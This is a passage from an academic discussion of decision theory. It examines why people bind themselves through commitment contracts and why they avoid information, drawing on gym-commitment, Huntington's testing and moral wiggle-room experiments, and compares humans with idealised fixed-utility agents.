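The trials so far treat accepting a commitment as a sign that people know they have a self-control problem. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this assumption with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could not earn them more money, but 64 per cent chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16.

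The researchers then offered the same people the opposite contract, which would pay $80 only if they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. Nearly half of the people who agreed to go more often also agreed, at the same threshold, to go less often. A person might sensibly sign either contract, but no single self-control problem gives her reason to sign both. If neither contract changed her behaviour, her expected losses from the two would total $80, because she would be sure to miss one of the conditions.

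Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or felt some pressure to accept them. They found little sign of carelessness. Fewer than 4 per cent of participants failed an attention check, and people who expected to go often correctly gave themselves a lower chance of meeting the "fewer visits" condition.

They also measured self-knowledge another way, by asking how much people would pay to receive a reward for each visit. A person with no self-control problem should pay roughly what she expects to earn. On average, participants expected to make 12.92 visits if they received $1 for each, but they would pay $18.30 for the reward. The extra $5.38 suggests that they valued the push to exercise. Part of it may only reflect a wish to please the researchers, but a more cautious estimate, which leaves out the $1 reward, still implies that people would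 pay $1.78 for each extra future visit.

Randomly chosen participants received a record of their past visits and a warning that members tend to overestimate how often they will go. This information raised what people would pay for a push to exercise, but it reduced acceptance of the "more visits" contracts by 8 percentage points. The drop in acceptance makes sense if participants had become less confident of meeting the condition. Someone who thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of going 12 times expects to lose $8 on the contract, while someone who thinks she has a 60 per cent chance expects to lose $32.

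The gym members needed the warning, since without any reward they predicted an average of 11.5 visits and made 7.2. Carrera and colleagues estimate from such figures that the average participant has a β of 0.55 but believes it is 0.84. Such a person would expect to do the task that costs 6 and pays 10, would pay nothing to be bound to it, and then wouldn't do it.

Participants who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it made about 3.5 more visits than they otherwise would have. But 35 per cent of those who took up a contract missed the target and lost the money, and others put off going and then crowded their visits into the last days. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who accepted the contracts were worse off by an average of $8 to $19, depending on the number of visits required, and that paying every member about $7.50 a visit would have worked better. These estimates cover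 one kind of contract in one gym, and they come from a model that measures welfare by people's long-run preferences, a standard not all economists accept. Still, they show that a commitment can change people's behaviour in the way they wanted and leave them worse off.

### Deciding without being bound

People also control their future conduct simply by deciding what to do. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, contrasts this with precommitment, which he regards as a way of manipulating one's later self. Precommitment changes the later choice by adding a physical restraint or a penalty that has nothing to do with the merits of the act, whereas a decision leaves the choice unchanged and gives the person a reason to act without weighing everything up again.

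Ferrero holds that a person is justified in relying on an earlier decision only if she has good grounds to think she would reach the same conclusion by considering the matter afresh. This suits an agent with fixed utilities, which can decide once, save itself the effort of thinking again, and follow through without the threat of a penalty. It doesn't help the present-biased person with the task, because she would reach a different conclusion if she thought about it again tomorrow. She needs either a real constraint or resoluteness.

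### Which reasons would a fixed-utility agent share?

The reasons that people have for binding themselves differ in how much they depend on human weakness.

| Reason for binding oneself | Would an agent with fixed utilities share it? |
|---|---|
| One's wants will change, through present bias or a Siren's song | No |
| One may lose control or reason badly | Yes, unless it is certain that it will act on its utilities and update correctly |
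| Resisting an option is unpleasant | Only if having the option lowers its utility |
| A spouse, relative or opponent will respond | Yes |
| One has misjudged the contract, or wants to please whoever offers it | A misjudged contract gives it no reason, but it might value pleasing someone |

Present bias is the clearest difference between people and agents with fixed utilities, and it is the explanation for why people bind themselves that the trial in India supports best. If an agent with fixed utilities were sure to work as hard as it had planned, and its choice affected nobody else, it would never set itself a target that could only reduce its pay.

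An expected-utility agent with fixed preferences might well lock up its savings if a husband or a cousin would otherwise ask for them. Elster came to a similar view of constitutions. In 1979 he treated them as a way for a people to protect itself from its own impulses, but in 2000 he argued that their makers often mean to bind other people, such as future majorities. Many private commitments are also open to both readings. A married woman with a locked account may be guarding her money from her husband, her relatives or her own wish to spend it, and nobody can tell which just from the fact that she opened the account.

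## Why do people avoid information?

An observer can learn little about someone's motives just from seeing that she left a test result unopened or locked her savings account. The person who left the result unopened may be afraid of the news, not trust herself with it, or want to be able to say that she didn't know.

Golman and colleagues divide the motives for active avoidance into hedonic motives, which concern how the news would make a person feel, and strategic motives, which concern what that person or someone else would do because of it. *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* similarly distinguishes not wanting to know something from not wanting to use it.

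An agent with fixed utilities can have hedonic motives if its utilities cover its state of mind as well as what happens to it. It can also want to stay ignorant because of how other people would respond, as Colin did. But its later self will want what it wants now, so it has reason to keep information from that self only if it expects to reason badly, as Ann does.

### Dread

In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed a version of expected utility theory in which people get utility from their psychological states, including their feelings about what may happen later. Such a person cares about her own credences as well as outcomes.

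Suppose someone has a 50 per cent risk of an incurable disease, and worry lowers her utility by 10p², where p is her credence that she is ill. Her present loss from worry is 2.5. A test would move her credence to 0 or 1 with equal probability, raising the average loss to 5, a further loss of 2.5. If the result also helped her plan her life, and that help added 2 to her utility, she should still be willing to give up as much as 0.5 in utility to avoid the test. If it added 4, she should take the test.

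She avoids the test only because her worry grows faster than the risk, so that a 50 per cent chance of illness worries her less than half as much as certainty. Suppose instead that worry lowered her utility by 10p, where p is her probability of being ill. She would then lose 5 without the test and an average of 5 with it, and she would take the test because it helps her plan. Ramsey's graph of expected utility against credence never bent downwards, which is why no test could do harm, but worry that grows faster than the risk makes it bend downwards. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a test that changes how she feels isn't free in his sense.

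### Testing for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited and incurable brain disorder. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation, and since 1993 a genetic test has been able to show whether they did. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test when they joined a research project. Over ten years about 7 per cent took it, and only about 5 per cent did so before they showed any signs of the disease.

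The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, or perhaps twice that with the consultations that most centres require. Insurance would have covered it, but many people paid for it themselves, probably to keep the result private. Oster and colleagues accept that people often put off things that would benefit them, and they think it would be hasty to reject standard theory because of low uptake alone.

They find better evidence in what untested people believed and did. Those whose examiners saw unmistakable signs of the disease put their own risk at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them said they had no chance of carrying the mutation. People who knew they carried it were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't. Those who were unsure retired at the same rate as people who knew they didn't carry it, rather than at some rate in between.

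Worry can't explain this behaviour if people's credences fit their evidence, because a worried person who knew her risk would still plan for it. Oster and colleagues therefore use a model by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, in which an untested person in effect chooses what to believe, perhaps by ignoring her symptoms, but has to act on that belief. Optimism makes the wait more pleasant but her decisions worse, and a test would end her freedom to be optimistic.

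Suppose a person has a 50 per cent risk of illness. Health is worth 1 to her and illness 0, and planning for the wrong one reduces her payoff by 0.4. Without the test, she convinces herself that she is healthy and plans accordingly. If anticipation has weight δ, she gets δ from anticipating good health, and later an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.3. With the test, she would expect 0.5δ from anticipation and 0.5 later. The test is therefore worth 0.2 − 0.5δ. If δ is 0.3, the test is worth only 0.05, so a small fee or some inconvenience would put her off. If δ is 0.5, she should pay up to 0.05 to avoid the test.

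With δ at 0.3, a person whose risk had risen to 75 per cent would value the test at 0.075, because planning for good health is now more likely to be a mistake. People in the study were indeed more likely to take the test as their signs of the disease increased. Other illnesses don't always follow this pattern. Golman and colleagues cite a finding that women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing.

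The economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler raised a related objection to models like Caplin and Leahy's. According to Golman and colleagues, they showed that when anticipation enters expected utility, a dislike of information doesn't depend on how likely the person thinks bad news is. The worrier above would refuse a test that didn't help her plan, whether her risk was 10 or 90 per cent. But real people seem to avoid information more when they think bad news is likely.

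Huntington disease itself may explain some of the optimism. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, review medical evidence that the disease damages parts of the brain involved in noticing one's own impairments. Patients who overrate their own abilities can still rate other people's accurately. In one study that followed known carriers, half of those who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at first. Klinowski and Paulsen also point out that, among Oster and colleagues' participants, the group with the most visible symptoms had the highest share reporting no risk at all. If people chose their beliefs as the model describes, that share could never rise with risk.

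This is a serious problem for the model's account of people who are already ill. It doesn't explain why people without the mutation also avoid the test, and Klinowski and Paulsen accept that the model may describe those people well.

People are much more willing to be tested for a disease if it can be treated. In a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi that Golman and colleagues review, between 33 and 47 per cent of people would take a genetic test for an untreatable condition, and between 80 and 93 per cent would take one if a treatment existed. We should expect this if people weigh their dread of a result against the use they can make of it.

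But they may weigh it badly. Another study in the same review followed people after bowel operations. Patients whose operation was permanent grew about as happy as the general population, while those who might later have it reversed grew more miserable. Uncertainty seems to have stopped them from adapting. Someone who avoids a diagnosis to protect her happiness may therefore be mistaken about her own feelings rather than have unusual utilities.

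### Keeping news from a later self

A present-biased person has another reason to avoid information. Carrillo and Mariotti's *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000) models someone who repeatedly decides whether to consume something that may harm her later. She can learn about the harm for free, but she can't commit in advance to what she will consume or learn.

Suppose she will have a chance to smoke tomorrow. Smoking would give her a pleasure of 4 at the time and harm her the day after, and she counts everything after the present at half. Today she discounts the pleasure and the harm equally, so she wants to smoke tomorrow only if the harm is below 4. When tomorrow comes, she will smoke if half the harm is below 4, which means any harm below 8. She thinks the harm is equally likely to be mild or severe:

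| Mild harm | Severe harm | Expected harm | If she learns nothing | If she learns the harm is mild | Value of learning, judged today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 9 | Doesn't smoke | Smokes | −0.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | Doesn't smoke | Smokes | +0.5 |

In the first row, good news would lead her to smoke even though the harm still outweighs the pleasure. Good news has a 1/2 chance, and today she values the result at 1/2 × (4 − 6) = −1, so she should pay up to 0.5 not to find out. In the second row, the mild harm is small enough that she would be glad to smoke, so she should find out. Information can make her worse off only if it might reveal a harm between 4 and 8, which is small enough that she would smoke tomorrow but too large for smoking to be worthwhile by today's standards.

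In Carrillo and Mariotti's full model, the agent can keep sampling evidence, and she may stop when further good news would tempt her later selves. They prove that all her selves are better off in every equilibrium where she stops early for this reason than in the one where she learns everything. Golman and colleagues illustrate the model with non-smokers who overestimate the risks of smoking and avoid accurate figures because they fear being tempted to smoke.

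A laboratory study by Huck, Szech and Wenner, also covered in Golman and colleagues' review, found that some people appeared to avoid information to manage their own motivation. Participants did tedious tasks for either €1 or €0.10 each, and some could choose whether to learn their rate before they started. Of those given the choice, 31.6 per cent declined. Those who declined worked as hard as people who knew they were on the high rate, and did significantly more than people who knew they were on the low one. Many of them said afterwards that they had feared low pay would discourage them or high pay would put them under pressure. Because they chose not to know their rate, rather than being assigned to that group, they may also have been harder workers to begin with. An agent with fixed utilities and no such worries would want to know its rate, because working hard for €0.10 might not be worthwhile.

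People also use ignorance for the opposite purpose, to indulge themselves now. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 per cent of participants ignored free information about calories, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. Woolley and Risen, whose work Golman and colleagues describe, asked people to imagine deciding whether to order a slice of cake. Nearly 63 per cent preferred not to know how many calories it contained, and these people were more likely to order it. When they were all shown a calorie count anyway, a high count made people less likely to order the cake, whether or not they had wanted to see it.

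A diner might cover up the calorie count to protect her health, because she fears that a low number would tempt her to order dessert. Or she might want the dessert and fear that a high number would stop her from ordering it. To tell which, an observer would need to know which result would change her order.

### Not knowing whom a choice hurts

The best-known experiment on ignorance as an excuse, by Dana, Weber and Kuang in 2007, gave one participant a choice between A and B. The choice also determined how much a second participant received. Each cell gives the chooser's payoff first:

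| | State I | State II |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |

The chooser knew that A paid her 6 and B paid her 5, but didn't know which state she was in. She could find out privately and for free, but only 56 per cent of choosers did. When choosers couldn't avoid knowing how their choice affected the other person, 74 per cent picked the fairer division. When they could stay ignorant, 47 per cent both found out and picked it.

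Neither ordinary selfishness nor ordinary concern for others accounts for the drop. Suppose the states are equally likely and the chooser adds w times the other person's payoff to her own. If w is 0, she picks A in either state and doesn't care whether she looks. If w is 0.5 and she doesn't look, she picks A, which is worth an average of 7.5. If she looks, she picks B in State I and A in State II, for an average of 8, so looking is worth 0.5 to her. No positive w gives her a reason to avoid looking.

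Some of the 44 per cent who didn't look may have been selfish people with no reason to bother. But selfish people would have picked A in any case, so they don't explain why fewer people were generous. Some choosers must have been willing to give up 1 if they knew the other person needed it, but preferred not to find out.

Grossman and van der Weele explain this in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* with a model of someone who cares what her choices reveal about her character. Taking A in State I after looking is strong evidence that she is selfish, while taking A without looking is weaker evidence. Suppose the first lowers her utility by 2 and the second by 0.3, and she otherwise cares only about her own payoff. If she looks, she picks B in State I for a utility of 5 and A in State II for 6, an average of 5.5. If she doesn't look, she picks A for 5.7, so she should pay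 up to 0.2 to stay ignorant.

The model makes predictions that don't follow from indifference. According to Golman and colleagues, Grossman and van der Weele found that more people look if they can do so after choosing, when the answer can no longer embarrass them, and that people who act selfishly without looking will pay to remain ignorant. In a follow-up by van der Weele, people looked more often when generosity cost them little, but increasing the harm that the selfish choice did to the other person had no effect on whether they looked.

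An agent that already knew its own utilities would learn nothing about its character from its choices, so it wouldn't need this kind of excuse for itself. It might still want one to give other people. The law often holds a person responsible for negligence only if she knew of a danger or could reasonably have been expected to know, so an agent with fixed utilities could have reason not to ask about dangers if a court might later examine what it knew.

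The pattern has held up across many experiments. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. If the people who chose to look behaved as they would have if told automatically, the avoiders account for the whole drop, and their rate of altruism fell by 15.6/0.4 = 39 percentage points.

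Participants who chose to learn the consequences were also 7 percentage points more likely to be generous, according to Medical Xpress (2023), which reports this as support for the self-image explanation. This is weak support on its own because generous people have more use for the information, as the calculation with w showed, so they would look more often even if nobody cared about self-image. All the experiments used variations on a single design, so the figures may not carry over to shoppers or managers.

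### Paying for useless information

People often seek information that can't help them, which suggests that they don't generally dislike news. In an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, cited by Golman and colleagues, participants paid to learn which state of the world they were in even though the same choice was best in every state. Golman and colleagues treat such results as a problem for theories that derive avoidance from a general dislike of emotional risk, because those theories predict much more avoidance than researchers observe.

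Pierson and Goodman (2014), in *Uncertainty and Denial*, asked 300 people to imagine spending an hour locked in a room, after which they might gain or lose a sum of money. They could learn whether this would happen at the start of the hour or when they left, and could do nothing about it before then. On average, they wanted to know at the start. This preference was stronger when the sum was larger, when the gain or loss was more likely, and when it was a loss.

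Pierson and Goodman suggest that the information did have a use, because people could use it to decide whether to spend the hour planning. In a simplified version of their model, planning takes an effort of 2 and is worth 5 if the event happens, and putting the matter out of mind is worth 1. At a probability of 0.5, someone who learns the answer plans only if the event will happen, for an average of 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 1.5. That is better than planning without knowing, which is worth 0.5, or putting the matter out of mind, which is worth 1. At a probability of 0.1, learning the answer is worth only 0.3, so she would rather not know.

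In a second experiment, participants imagined paying for the answer. Their interest peaked at an intermediate probability, as the model predicts, but the effect was small, and imagined payments are weaker evidence than real ones. Still, the model shows how one motive can lead a person to seek information in one case and refuse it in another, even if that person neither values knowledge for its own sake nor dreads it.

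People also sometimes pay for information that harms them. Someone who knows a fact tends to overestimate how many others know it, which makes her worse at predicting them. Golman and colleagues describe evidence that people don't foresee this, so they buy the information and lose money on their predictions.

### Is it all expected utility with richer outcomes?

A defender of expected utility theory can reply that most of these people are maximising expected utility if we count dread, curiosity and self-respect among the outcomes. On this view, a person who refuses a test is avoiding a real loss, like the passenger who pays not to hear how the mystery play ends.

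The reply works well for dread, and it can yield testable predictions. One model in Golman and colleagues' review, by Botond Kőszegi, implies that nobody will avoid a diagnosis for a disease known to be perfectly treatable. People are much more willing to be tested when a treatment exists, as such a model would lead us to expect. Widespread avoidance of tests for curable diseases would have counted against it.

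Explaining these choices by feelings becomes a problem when a theorist picks the feelings to fit each case, such as dread when someone refuses a test and curiosity when someone buys one. Any freedom to redescribe outcomes can be misused in the same way. Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, recalled that he began by adding psychological forces to economic models and became "obsessed with testability" along the way.

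One safeguard is to infer a person's feelings from some of her choices, then use those feelings to predict her other choices. Suppose someone would pay at most 2.5 to avoid a test that couldn't help her when her risk is 50 per cent. If her worry is as bad for her as losing 10p², where p is the risk, she should pay up to 0.9 to avoid the test when her risk is 10 per cent. If she instead pays to take it, that account of her worry is wrong. The theorist can propose another, but must test it against new choices too.

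Another safeguard is to build a model that includes the standard theory as a special case. Oster and colleagues' model becomes the standard one when δ is 0, so the same data can count for or against adding anticipation. They argue that the standard model can't explain why untested people were so optimistic, or why people took the test to confirm what their symptoms already indicated. In a second set of data, 75 per cent of people who noticed symptoms before being tested later took a confirmatory test.

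But besides enriching the outcomes, their model lets people hold beliefs that their evidence doesn't support, which no expected-utility agent that conditionalises could do. The present-biased smoker doesn't fit the reply either. Treating smoking today and smoking tomorrow as different outcomes doesn't help, because she changes her mind about whether to smoke a particular cigarette on a particular day. To make her a maximiser both before and after she changes her mind, we would have to give her a new utility function each morning, so her utilities would no longer be fixed.
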